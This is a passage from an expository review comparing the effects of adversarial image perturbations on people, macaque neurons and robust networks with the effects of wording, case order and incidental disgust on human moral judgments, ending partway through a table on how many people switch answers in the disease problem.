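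At epsilon 2, where people favoured the targeted copy 52% of the time, no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps. For a picture of this size, the l2 norm of such a perturbation is at most 3, a tenth of the limit used for the 90% and 60% figures. Those figures therefore do not show that people change their answers under perturbations as faint as those that fool ordinary networks. But perturbation size does not explain the difference between the two kinds of network, because the perturbations in the flashed pictures of 2018 had an epsilon of 32, equivalent to an l2 norm of about 49, and reduced accuracy by less than ten points.

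An l2 budget also allows uneven changes. If a perturbation uses the whole budget of 30 on a tenth of the pixel values, each moves by about 62 steps, which is enough to draw a visible ear or beak. For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two unrelated photographs at about 130, and estimate that people can still recognize images with random noise of up to about 30.

### Cells in the monkey brain

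Much fainter changes can have large effects on individual brain cells. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway for recognising objects. They measured a site's sensitivity as the largest change in response they could produce within a limit on how much the image changed, divided by the response's normal variation from picture to picture. To find effective perturbations, they attacked a network model of the sites and refitted it to new recordings over six days.

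Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's cells, but units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive. The cells may be more sensitive than these measurements suggest, because the researchers could attack them only through an imperfect model. With an l2 budget of about 4 on average, the researchers could make a recording site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its preferred ones. People could hardly notice the smallest perturbations. When asked whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, they were right 51% of the time at a budget of 1, and guessing would give 50%.

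Guo and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile such sensitive cells with apparently stable vision. Recognition may be less stable than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors of single cells by combining signals from many cells or through later processing. The human results at a budget of 30 give some support to the first explanation but do not rule out substantial correction at smaller budgets.

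In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) controlled such cells more selectively. They used a robust network to design perturbations that raised the activity of chosen sites in three macaques while leaving neighbouring sites largely unchanged. On average, the intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects, though the network had predicted a stronger and more precise effect. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of these cells may correspond to the same percept. If so, a change in the cells' activity is weak evidence that the animal's judgment would change. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the experiment did not test what they saw.

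### Whether the altered picture still shows a dog

If a perturbation turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, people who then call it a cat are correct. This is not evidence that people are brittle, because premise 1 of the brittleness argument requires the correct answer to stay the same.

Limiting the size of a perturbation does not prevent it from changing what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change with an l2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of 22. Random noise with the same norm is nearly invisible. They also prove that no easily constructed measure of distance would solve the problem. If a measure always placed pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different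 things, one could classify any picture by its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the measure is as hard as classifying the pictures.

Guo and colleagues used this result to criticise the 2018 experiment, arguing that with a budget above 20, anyone can change what people see by pasting in another object. Lee and DiCarlo worked on both Guo's paper and the 2023 experiment, whose main results use a budget of 30, so the criticism applies there too. The blending test partly answers this criticism by showing that a crude mixture of two photographs is not enough. But the changes designed with a robust network may still draw the second animal, only more efficiently than blending does.

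Elsayed and colleagues had an answer to this objection for flashed pictures. People with unlimited time would generally still give the original label, so their unhurried judgment can serve as the standard by which the hurried one is a mistake. The researchers warned that any attempt to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard than human labels.

That answer doesn't work for the images made with robust networks. People responded much the same way at 800 milliseconds as at 100, so there is no sign that a slower judgment corrects the faster one. An exposure of 800 milliseconds is still short, but Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases in a separate study where people classified still images of ten kinds of object. They examined 2,629 images that had fooled their best robust network, with each colour value changed by at most 8 steps. Three members of the research team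 and the language model GPT-4 labelled the images. The researchers judged 727 of them "invalid", meaning that the original object was no longer clearly visible. For 39% of these, most of the human raters gave the same wrong label as the network.

Three raters from the team that ran the study are too few for a precise estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues blame the images, whereas Gaziv and colleagues describe similar changes as disruptions of human perception. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, also leans towards blaming the images. In an informal demonstration with two pictures, a lecture audience choosing from a short list of labels mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as a strong classifier had done. Fort suggests that in such cases the attack may have changed the features that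 both people and the classifier use to recognise the scene.

More human labels would not settle the disagreement. If the correct label is whatever unhurried people say, no experiment could show that unhurried people as a group had been fooled. But if it is whatever the original photograph showed, then anyone who sees a pineapple where the goldfinch used to be is making a mistake, which is absurd.

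A better test might use the standard of invariance from research on framing. Researchers could show people the original and altered pictures side by side and ask whether both show the same animal. Someone who had called the altered picture a cat would be admitting an error if they now saw a dog with odd shading, but not if they insisted that one picture showed a dog and the other a cat.

If the pictures really have changed category, they do not show that people are brittle. They do not show that the robust network is brittle either, because it was right to change its label. The objection does less damage to the bolder claim that shared errors point to shared concepts. That claim depends on people and the network responding in the same direction to the same small changes, which they do whether or not the pictures have changed category. This agreement is far stronger than the agreement found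 with ordinary networks.

### Images on which networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid having to decide what an altered picture really shows. A controversial stimulus is an input optimised so that two models confidently disagree about it. To make one, Golan and colleagues pick two labels, such as 7 for model A and 3 for model B, and adjust an image to raise whichever is lower, the probability A gives to "7" or the probability B gives to "3". Their full score also penalises a model that finds both digits in the image. Because the models disagree, people's answers always count against at least one of them.

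In an experiment with handwritten digits, pairs of ordinary networks produced images that people could not recognise. When one of the networks had gone through adversarial training with an l2 budget, traces of digits appeared, and people tended to see the same digit that this network classified the image as. This agrees with the results from perturbed photographs.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) that people often could not recognise the images when both networks were robust. Such images are a weak test of where the line between two categories falls, because classifiers learn to tell objects from one another, not from meaningless patterns. Reznik and colleagues therefore compared four leading robust networks, trained on ImageNet, by searching the possible outputs of an image generator for images that look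 like objects instead of static. For every pair of networks and every pair of categories from a set of eight, which included golden retriever and lion, they looked for images that the two networks confidently labelled differently, one choosing the first category and the other choosing the second. They kept 1,008 images. Sixty people, with no time limit, chose between the two labels and rated their confidence, and ten people judged each image.

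| Who or what predicts a person's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four robust networks | made using that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | the same | 85.0–86.8% |
| One of the four robust networks | made using the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| Seventeen further robust networks, on average | all | 67.3% |
| Another person, on average | all | 81.3% |

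The figures in the first row do not measure how often robust networks are wrong in general. Whichever label a person chose agreed with exactly one of the two networks used to make the image, so the four networks had to average about 50% however people answered. Even four networks with nearly human categories would average about 50% if each made a few errors in different places, because the search would find those places.

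The experiment could have identified a network that people agreed with. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that correctly predicted how likely people were to choose each label scored 85.5 to 87.9% on images made to target it. None of the real networks came close, and people did not clearly favour one network over the other in any of the six pairs. People were not merely guessing, since they largely agreed with each other, yet the networks did no better than chance even on images that all ten people labelled the same way. By human standards, each of the four networks is therefore confidently wrong about many images that people find fairly easy to sort. A finer measure that took confidence into account showed a weak positive relation for the two convolutional networks and none clearly above chance for the other two.

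Reznik and colleagues did not use the other seventeen networks to make or choose the images, so these networks give a better estimate of how much robust networks in general differ from people. A network agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The more robust of these networks were not detectably closer to people, but a comparison of only seventeen could miss a modest relationship.

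### How both results can be true

Two systems can respond to the same features and still classify some cases differently. For example, both might add up the same evidence that a picture shows a cat and not a dog, but one answers "cat" when the total passes 5 and the other when it passes 10. Any change that pushes the first towards "cat" also pushes the second, and a large enough change makes both answer "cat". But they disagree about every picture that scores between 5 and 10. A difference in thresholds could also explain why people needed a larger perturbation than the robust network did.

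The two experiments also had different aims. Gaziv and colleagues tested whether image changes that alter a robust network's responses also alter people's, and a partial overlap in the features each relies on is enough to produce that effect. Reznik and colleagues searched for places where the overlap ends. Adversarial training does little to shape the network's responses there, because it requires the label to stay the same within a small distance of the training pictures but does not directly determine where the boundary between two categories should lie further out.

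Making a network more stable can even move it further from human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues manually altered 50 handwritten digits, within a set limit on the size of the change, until each looked to them like a different digit. In 88% of cases, at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one robust network would keep its correct answer on 87% of ordinary test digits under any change within that limit. On the altered digits, this network agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the old label. Having the concept of a 5 includes changing one's answer when a 3 becomes a 5, so keeping the same answer under small changes is not enough for a network to have human concepts.

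The two experiments may conflict partly because their networks were trained for different kinds of robustness. All the networks Reznik and colleagues tested had been trained to resist image changes with a limit on the change to each pixel, while the most effective network in the 2023 experiment had been trained with a limit on the total change. Gaziv and colleagues found that images made using networks trained with a per-pixel limit were much less effective at steering people towards a chosen category. Networks trained with a limit on the total change might do better on controversial stimuli, but Reznik and colleagues did not test any.

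Reznik and colleagues searched for images that divide networks but not for images that divide people, so their comparison between the two is also unbalanced. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something close to the missing search. They generated images near the boundaries between digits in several networks and collected labels from 246 people, who often disagreed about them. They then tuned networks to individual participants' answers. These networks predicted a person's choices about 5 percentage points better than a network tuned to the whole group. Pairs of them could also be used to generate images that drew two particular people towards different digits more often than a random baseline did. People's boundaries therefore differ too, and an optimiser can exploit the differences. On images optimised to divide people, the 81.3%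 agreement between them might be lower, and the gap between people and networks might be smaller.

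## How far wording, order and irrelevant circumstances move moral judgments

It should be easier to alter a moral case without changing the correct answer than to alter a photograph without changing the correct label. An optimiser may alter a photograph of a dog until people are right to call it a cat, but if 600 people are at risk, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome.

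*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes how a case is presented from the circumstances of the person judging it. Experimenters have varied the presentation mainly by describing outcomes as gains or losses, or by changing the order in which people read several cases. They have varied the circumstances by, for example, releasing a foul smell or having people wash their hands first. The evidence on wording, order and circumstances differs so much in quality that a single figure for human susceptibility would be misleading.

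### Lives saved and lives lost

In the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman found that 72% of people preferred the sure option to the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but only 22% did when they were described in terms of deaths. The sure option saves 200 of the 600 people and the gamble saves 200 on average, so neither is better in expected number of survivors.

To compare results like this across studies, researchers use d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For a choice between two options, a standard way to estimate d is to multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π. In the disease problem, the odds of choosing the sure option were 72 to 28 in one group and 22 to 78 in the other, a ratio of about 9, which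 makes d about 1.2.

Later experiments have found smaller effects on average. McDonald and colleagues searched the published literature for experiments that described a moral case in positive and negative terms without changing the expected outcome. They found 146 experiments in 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. When each person saw only one version, the pooled effect was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

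If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, a random person from the group with the higher average outscores a random person from the other group with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The formula divides by √2 because the difference between two random people's scores varies more than either score does. The probability is 50% with no effect and about 64% with a d of 0.50. If people are otherwise evenly divided on a choice, a d of 0.50 means that about 61% of one group and 39% of the other choose a given option.

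The effect hardly depended on who took part or where. It was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for others, a difference that chance could explain, and 0.50 both online and in person. It was 0.51 for cases that put lives at risk and 0.43 for other cases. This difference was not reliable either, although only 25 results came from cases without a risk to life. McDonald and colleagues could not test for a difference between men and women, because too many studies did not report how many of each took part. Experiments that showed both versions to the same people gave a d of 0.67, but this is calculated differently, so it does not mean that the effect was larger.

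The effect was larger for the original disease problem (0.55) than for all other cases combined (0.46). Of the 243 results in this comparison, 116 came from the original problem, 91 from adaptations that changed, for instance, the number of lives or the type of catastrophe, and only 36 from other moral cases. The adaptations averaged 0.53, so the other moral cases must have averaged well below 0.46, or about 0.3 if every result counted equally. The pooled figure of 0.50 therefore mostly reflects one problem and its variants.

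Researchers also disagree about whether the disease problem measures moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, leaves it out of a review of moral framing effects, arguing that choosing an action is different from evaluating it morally. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, count it as moral because the choice concerns other people's lives. McDonald and colleagues include it even though their criteria exclude experiments that ask only for a choice or a preference, and the disease problem asks which programme people would favour. Someone could favour the sure option and still think both programmes permissible, so a change in their answer need not mean a change in what they consider wrong.

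Describing outcomes as gains or losses also affects moral judgments when no gamble is involved. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 1993 experiment in which half the participants read that throwing the switch would result in one death and doing nothing would result in five. The rest read that throwing the switch would save the five and doing nothing would save the one. Agreement with the options differed considerably between the two wordings, both among 361 people and in a separate sample of 60. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) also found that "kill" and "save" wordings had a strong effect across several dilemmas.

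### Correcting for missing studies

If journals prefer striking results, the average published effect will be too large. To check for this, McDonald and colleagues plotted each effect's size against the study's precision. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. But small studies with small effects were largely missing, and many results lay right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected weaker results or that researchers, perhaps unconsciously, adjusted their analyses until the results reached significance.

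They then applied a correction called trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies to the plot until it is symmetrical. Adding 93 studies lowered the average to 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). At that size, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, and an evenly divided choice becomes roughly 55% against 45%.

The correction assumes that the plot would be symmetrical if nobody had held back any results. But small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, such as a more carefully controlled setting or a case that produces a stronger reaction. The assumption is especially doubtful when the true effect varies between studies, and McDonald and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. Adding mirror-image studies also doesn't remove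 the bias if researchers pushed weak results over the significance threshold. It is therefore reasonable to treat the figure of 0.22 as a warning about how much the published average may be inflated, but not as a measurement.

That estimate is probably too low for the disease problem itself. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave versions of the problem to academics, including 903 from outside philosophy. Among these non-philosophers, 83% chose the gamble when the first version they saw described deaths, compared with 43% when it described people being saved. The difference is a d of about 1.0, and the sample is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation. This is only one study of an unusual population, but it makes it hard to believe that selective publication accounts for most of the classic effect. It is much less certain how strongly the description of outcomes affects moral judgments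 in general.

Although the tasks are very different, even the corrected framing effect is comparable in size to the effects of adversarial images. When people chose between two perturbed copies of a photograph, the attack moved their choices 2 percentage points from an even split at the weakest setting and 5 to 7 points overall. Swapping the perturbations between the copies would therefore change the share choosing a given copy by twice as much, about 4 points at the weakest setting and 10 to 14 points overall. A framing effect of 0.22 changes an evenly divided choice by about 10 points, and nobody used an optimiser to find the wording.

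### The order of cases

Most research on order uses the trolley problem and a second version in which saving the five requires pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People tend to approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the person. An order effect occurs when they judge one case differently after judging the other.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people three series of dilemmas, each in two orders. They reported that order mattered in the series made up entirely of trolley cases but had no major effect in the other two. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found an effect in one of those two. In that series, the trolley case came before or after two cases in which someone could save five dying people by killing a healthy person, for example to take the person's organs. Agreement with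 diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it came last, on a scale from −5 to +5. The original analysis tested whether the whole pattern of answers changed, whereas Wiegmann and colleagues compared the cases one at a time. Their method is better at detecting an effect on a single case, but it is also more likely to produce a false positive. Only about 30 people saw each order, so the 1996 evidence is no more than suggestive.

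Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 people, in which a runaway train threatened three workers. They placed three intermediate cases between pushing someone off a bridge and diverting the train, so that each case differed only slightly from the one before. Half the participants started with pushing and half with diverting. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 also rejected diverting the train at the end. Most of those who started with diverting approved of it. The order therefore changed the majority's verdict on diverting, which earlier experiments had not found. The researchers suggest that the small steps made it hard to see any case as different in kind from the last, but no group skipped the steps, so this remains a guess.

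The table shows how judgments of one case changed in several experiments.

| Experiment | People | Judgment | When the case came first | When it came after the other case or cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrinovich and O'Neill | 59 | Agreement with diverting the trolley, −5 to +5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello | 62 | Diverting the trolley is acceptable | 94% | 78% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | 50 | Karl should not divert the train | 32% | 68% |
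| Schwitzgebel and Cushman | 1,395 | Badness of diverting the boxcar, 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The last row is the most informative because its sample is large. By comparison, the 16-point difference in the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues comes to about five answers. The participants in the last row all had graduate degrees, and about a third were philosophers, who were no less affected than the rest. The one-point difference in that row corresponds to a d of 0.62, which is larger than the average effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses.

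Judgments of harsher cases change less with the order of the questions, but they do change. Several authors have concluded that a harsh verdict on pushing carries over to diverting, while a lenient verdict on diverting does not carry over to pushing. Wiegmann and colleagues found the same average rating for pushing, 2.16 out of 6, in both orders, but with 25 people in each order, they could not have detected a small change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could, and they found that people rated pushing slightly less bad after judging diverting, at 5.2 instead of 5.5 (d = 0.18). For a version in which the victim drops through a trapdoor, the rating fell from 4.8 to 4.3 (d = 0.31).

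Order effects also appear outside trolley cases. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Haidt and Baron about Nick, who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. When people first read that the buyer was a stranger and later that the buyer was a friend, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. Order had little effect in other cases from the same review, which asked whether an act is worse when bad luck makes its outcome worse, as when a drunk driver happens to kill someone. In two sets of these cases, order changed by 8 points and 4 points the share of people who judged the lucky and unlucky acts equally. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reports no order effect between the two standard trolley cases when an unrelated question separated them, which might mean that order matters only when one case directly follows the other.

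Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, think the effects are small. They cite a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which judging a pushing case first changed ratings of diverting the trolley by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They are right that this is far from the kind of change they wanted to explain, as when a society stops accepting slavery. But a much smaller effect can count against the brittleness argument. If that argument assumes that someone with the concept would never change their verdict because of the order of the cases, even a modest change is a counterexample. Rehren and Blunden also warn against generalising from trolley cases to everyday morality, and that warning applies here too.

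### When an earlier case pushes judgment away

In the trolley experiments, the second judgment usually moves towards the first. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) report five studies using legal cases, with 1,023 people in total, and found that the second judgment can also move away from the first.

In one study, 199 people imagined being a judge who had to decide whether a patient could lawfully commit suicide on hospital premises to donate organs. They considered two cases, one involving a patient with multiple sclerosis and the other a patient with long-term depression. The application from the patient with multiple sclerosis was granted by 62% of those who considered it first, but by 39% of those who had already considered the patient with depression, whom most people refused. Its average acceptability rating was also lower when it came second,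 at 43.4 out of 100 compared with 57.9 (d = 0.43). The acceptability rating for the patient with depression did not differ reliably with order.

Another study, with about 200 people, used a scenario inspired by a nineteenth-century murder trial. Three sailors are starving in a lifeboat. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the sleeping apprentice and eat the body. In the other, all three draw lots, and the captain loses and accepts death. People found the killers' defence of necessity much more reasonable when the crew had drawn lots. Those who read that version first rated the defence of the apprentice's killers at 36.2 out of 100, compared with 51.5 among those who hadn't (d = 0.51). They were also more likely to find those killers guilty (82% compared with 71%), though chance could explain that difference.

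A wish to be consistent would make the second verdict more like the first, so it cannot explain this result. Perhaps drawing lots made people notice that nobody had given the apprentice a chance. But Troop and Lagnado tried to draw attention to such features in other ways and did not produce the same effect. In the lifeboat study, 61% of participants said the first case had not influenced them.

Knowing that people show order effects isn't enough to predict which way a particular judgment will move, so an AI system that becomes harsher after one case and more lenient after another may or may not resemble people. Comparing the two requires a human baseline for the same cases in the same order. People's judgments also depend on whether they see the cases together. In *Moral preference reversals*, Sager reports six studies in which 719 people judged two ways of killing one person to save others.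 When people rated the acts separately, they rated directly killing someone to save many as worse than indirectly killing someone to save a few. When they rated the acts side by side, the ranking reversed.

### Verdicts and the features behind them

Having a moral concept also involves treating the right features as relevant, and judgments of relevance may be more stable than verdicts. In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) asked people whether the bystander's death counts against acting in a trolley case, and whether saving the five counts in favour. In an experiment with 199 people, changing the person who had to act from "Abigail" to "you" had no detectable effect on the answers, although other researchers have found that this change affects verdicts. After further experiments that included order and the disease problem, Andow concluded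 that the burden of proof is now on anyone who thinks framing badly affects judgments of relevance.

The stability is less impressive than it sounds. About a quarter of participants did not agree that causing a bystander's death counts against an action, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. In a second experiment, each person judged both diverting the trolley and pushing someone off a bridge, and 20% changed their answer between the two cases about whether saving five lives counts in favour, though it should count equally in both. *Intuitions about moral relevance*, by Dabbagh, later found more agreement about which features matter. If the pattern holds, a framing effect may change how heavily people weigh harm against lives saved without changing their view that both matter.

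### Reading a dilemma in a foreign language

Translating a dilemma also changes its wording without changing the facts. Several studies found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for the sake of others when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. One explanation is that a foreign language dampens the emotional response. In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) consider another possibility, that it makes people less sure of their first answer and so more inclined to reconsider it.

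The effect is slight. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a meta-analysis that found it only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, such as pushing someone off a footbridge, and even there it was below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The meta-analysis found no significant effect in dilemmas without direct contact, such as diverting a trolley.

Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, gave 52 students 16 dilemmas, half in Catalan and half in Spanish, and found that the language made no difference to their choices. The students had spoken both languages from an early age, so we can't infer much from this result about people who struggle with a second language. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, found that proficiency and comprehension mattered among Russian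 speakers reading English. Some readers may therefore miss part of the story and judge a different case, and a change in their verdict would then not be a framing effect. This makes translation a poor choice for a human baseline.

### Disgust and cleanliness

The most memorable experiments in this field changed the state of the person judging rather than the case. In one, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often". They then read about Dan, a student representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of those who felt disgust found his conduct morally suspect, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". Other researchers sprayed a foul smell, served a bitter drink or had people unscramble sentences about cleanliness, and reported that moral judgments became harsher or milder as a result.

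Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies of whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, so a random person in the disgusted group would judge more harshly than a random person in the other group about 53% of the time. Correcting for publication bias reduced the effect to −0.01, effectively zero. They consider their estimate an upper limit because many of the studies had flaws.

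The small size of the original studies helps explain how such findings could appear and then fail to replicate. The first sentence-unscrambling experiment had 20 people in each group. At that size, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.11, every significant result would either exaggerate it by a factor of about six or more, or point the wrong way. Detecting an effect of 0.11 reliably would take about 1,300 people in each group.

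Later studies were larger, but not that large. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists repeats of the sentence-unscrambling experiment with 229 and 731 people, one of a hand-washing experiment with 126, and two that asked people to describe a disgusting memory, with 478 and 934. It reports that multiple direct replications in this field have failed. It adds that experimenters often found the predicted effect on moral judgment even though they could not confirm that they had made people feel disgusted or clean. By contrast, the survey concludes that order effects are probably real, even after allowing for some publication bias.

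The hypnosis, foul-smell, bitter-drink, hand-washing and sentence-unscrambling findings can therefore no longer serve as a human baseline, or as evidence that human moral judgment is as fragile as an image classifier. A weak effect remains possible, particularly for tastes and smells, where Landy and Goodwin found the strongest uncorrected effect. Even if the findings had held up, the comparison would have been odd, because a smell in the room is not a perturbation of the case people are judging.

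## When a framing effect is an error, and whether reflection removes it

If two descriptions of an action are morally equivalent, the action cannot be wrong under one and permissible under the other. Anyone who gives opposite verdicts has therefore made at least one mistake, even though there is no agreed list of correct moral answers and nobody may be able to tell which verdict is mistaken. In Demaree-Cotton's example, someone who thinks it wrong to divert the trolley should still think so when a speaker with a Scottish accent describes the case, because an accent has no bearing on right and wrong.

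The reasoning also applies when each person sees only one version. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, 32% of people who judged the case first said that Karl should not divert the train, compared with 68% of those who judged it last. If Karl should not divert it, 68% of the first group and 32% of the second were wrong. If he may divert it, those percentages are reversed. Either way, half of all the verdicts were wrong. In general, the average error rate must be at least half the difference between the groups. Consistent verdicts prove much less, because someone can give the same wrong answer every time, as Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?*.

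This argument holds only if the two descriptions do not differ in any relevant way and the question has one correct answer. Critics of framing research have disputed both assumptions.

### What a choice of words reveals

"80% of patients survive" and "20% of patients die" are logically equivalent, because neither can be true without the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, argue that logical equivalence is not enough to make it an error to respond to the two descriptions differently. The descriptions must also be information equivalent, which means that a listener learns nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

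Suppose doctors mention survival 80% of the time when a new treatment is better than the usual one and 50% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise mention deaths. A patient who started out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, after hearing about survival, and at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, after hearing about deaths. The doctor's choice of words is evidence, so it would be a mistake for the patient to ignore it.

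McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, review experiments which suggest that people give and pick up on such hints. In one, each participant poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, and then had to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full.

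Another experiment linked the hint to people's judgments. People thought a basketball player more valuable if they read that the player "made 40% of shots" than if they read "missed 60% of shots". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates, which made the player look better by comparison. A third group read an unframed record, with both percentages, and an estimate from someone in the second group. They too rated the player higher when the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, but they were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of a medical question.

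Under the definition used here, a change of judgment in response to relevant information is not a framing effect. In a laboratory, however, the experimenter normally assigns the wording at random, so the wording carries no relevant information. A participant who infers some from it has drawn a reasonable but false conclusion.

The disease problem is harder to explain in this way. Both programmes in a given version use the same kind of wording, either lives saved or deaths, so the wording would have to hint at something that favours the sure option over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that it does. People also have little reason to read a hint into the order of cases if they realise that a computer shuffled them, though an earlier case might still draw attention to a relevant feature of a later one.

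### Whether "200" means exactly 200

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, raises a different objection, specific to the disease problem. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. If people read the numbers this way, the sure option means at least 200 survivors in one version and at least 400 deaths in the other. It would then make sense to choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

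Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and then asked how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of those who answered, 64% read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The wording affected the choices only of those who read it as "at least". In another condition, Mandel completed the description of the sure option by stating that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. The share who read the number as "at least" fell to 24%, and the framing effect disappeared.

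People were asked what the number meant after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that best justified their choice. The completed description is also an ambiguous test, because it tells both groups how many people live and how many die. That could remove a framing effect even among people who already read the number as exact.

Adding the word "exactly" is a cleaner test. When Mandel did this, 59% chose the sure option in the version about lives saved and 43% in the version about deaths, compared with 58% and 26% under the original wording. But only about 38 people saw each version, and chance could explain why the effect shrank (p = 0.29). In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and still found a strong effect. They also report results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in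 class every year. Over two years, with 250 students in total, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people for certain, and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Some people probably read the numbers as minimums, but that reading cannot explain most of the effect.

### When there may be no single right answer

Someone who cares only about the average number of survivors has no reason to prefer either option in the disease problem, and could choose one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues argue that many other choices are like this because people's values do not always determine which option is better. They cite Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. In the disease problem, someone might want both to guarantee that some people survive and to keep the chance that everyone does. If each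 description brings a different one of these aims to mind, the person's choices will change with the wording without either choice necessarily being wrong.

This is a good objection to treating the disease problem as evidence of moral error, but it is weaker against experiments that ask whether an act is wrong. Even if a person has no settled view about diverting a trolley, the same act cannot be both wrong and permissible. The trolley experiments are therefore better evidence of error than the disease problem, even though their effects are often less well measured.

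Kahneman and Tversky tried to avoid disputes about whether two versions of a problem are equivalent by letting participants decide, and reported that participants wanted to answer both versions consistently. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for this. In two experiments from 1993, Deborah Frisch asked people who had answered two versions of a problem differently whether they should have treated them the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in the other 47% did.

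McKenzie and colleagues asked a similar question in their own experiment. People rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.4, slightly toward "reasonable". It was 1.3 among people who had just answered differently themselves and 0.1 among the rest. Reading arguments for and against consistency made almost no difference. People who have just contradicted themselves have a motive to call it reasonable, so these ratings do not prove that they were right, but they do mean that many of them are not breaking a rule they accept.

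### How many people switch

Even if two descriptions are equivalent, comparing two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the wording. In the disease problem, 72% of one group and 22% of the other chose the sure option, so the wording would change the answers of at least 50% of people.

Let a be the share of people who would choose the sure option in both versions. Then 72% − a would choose it only in the version about lives saved, and 22% − a only in the version about deaths. These two groups are the people who switch, and they total 94% − 2a. Since only 22% choose the sure option in the version about deaths, a cannot be more than 22%, so at least 50% switch. But a could also be zero, in which case 94% switch. The table shows these two extremes.

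| Lives saved | Deaths | If as few as possible switch | If as many as possible switch |
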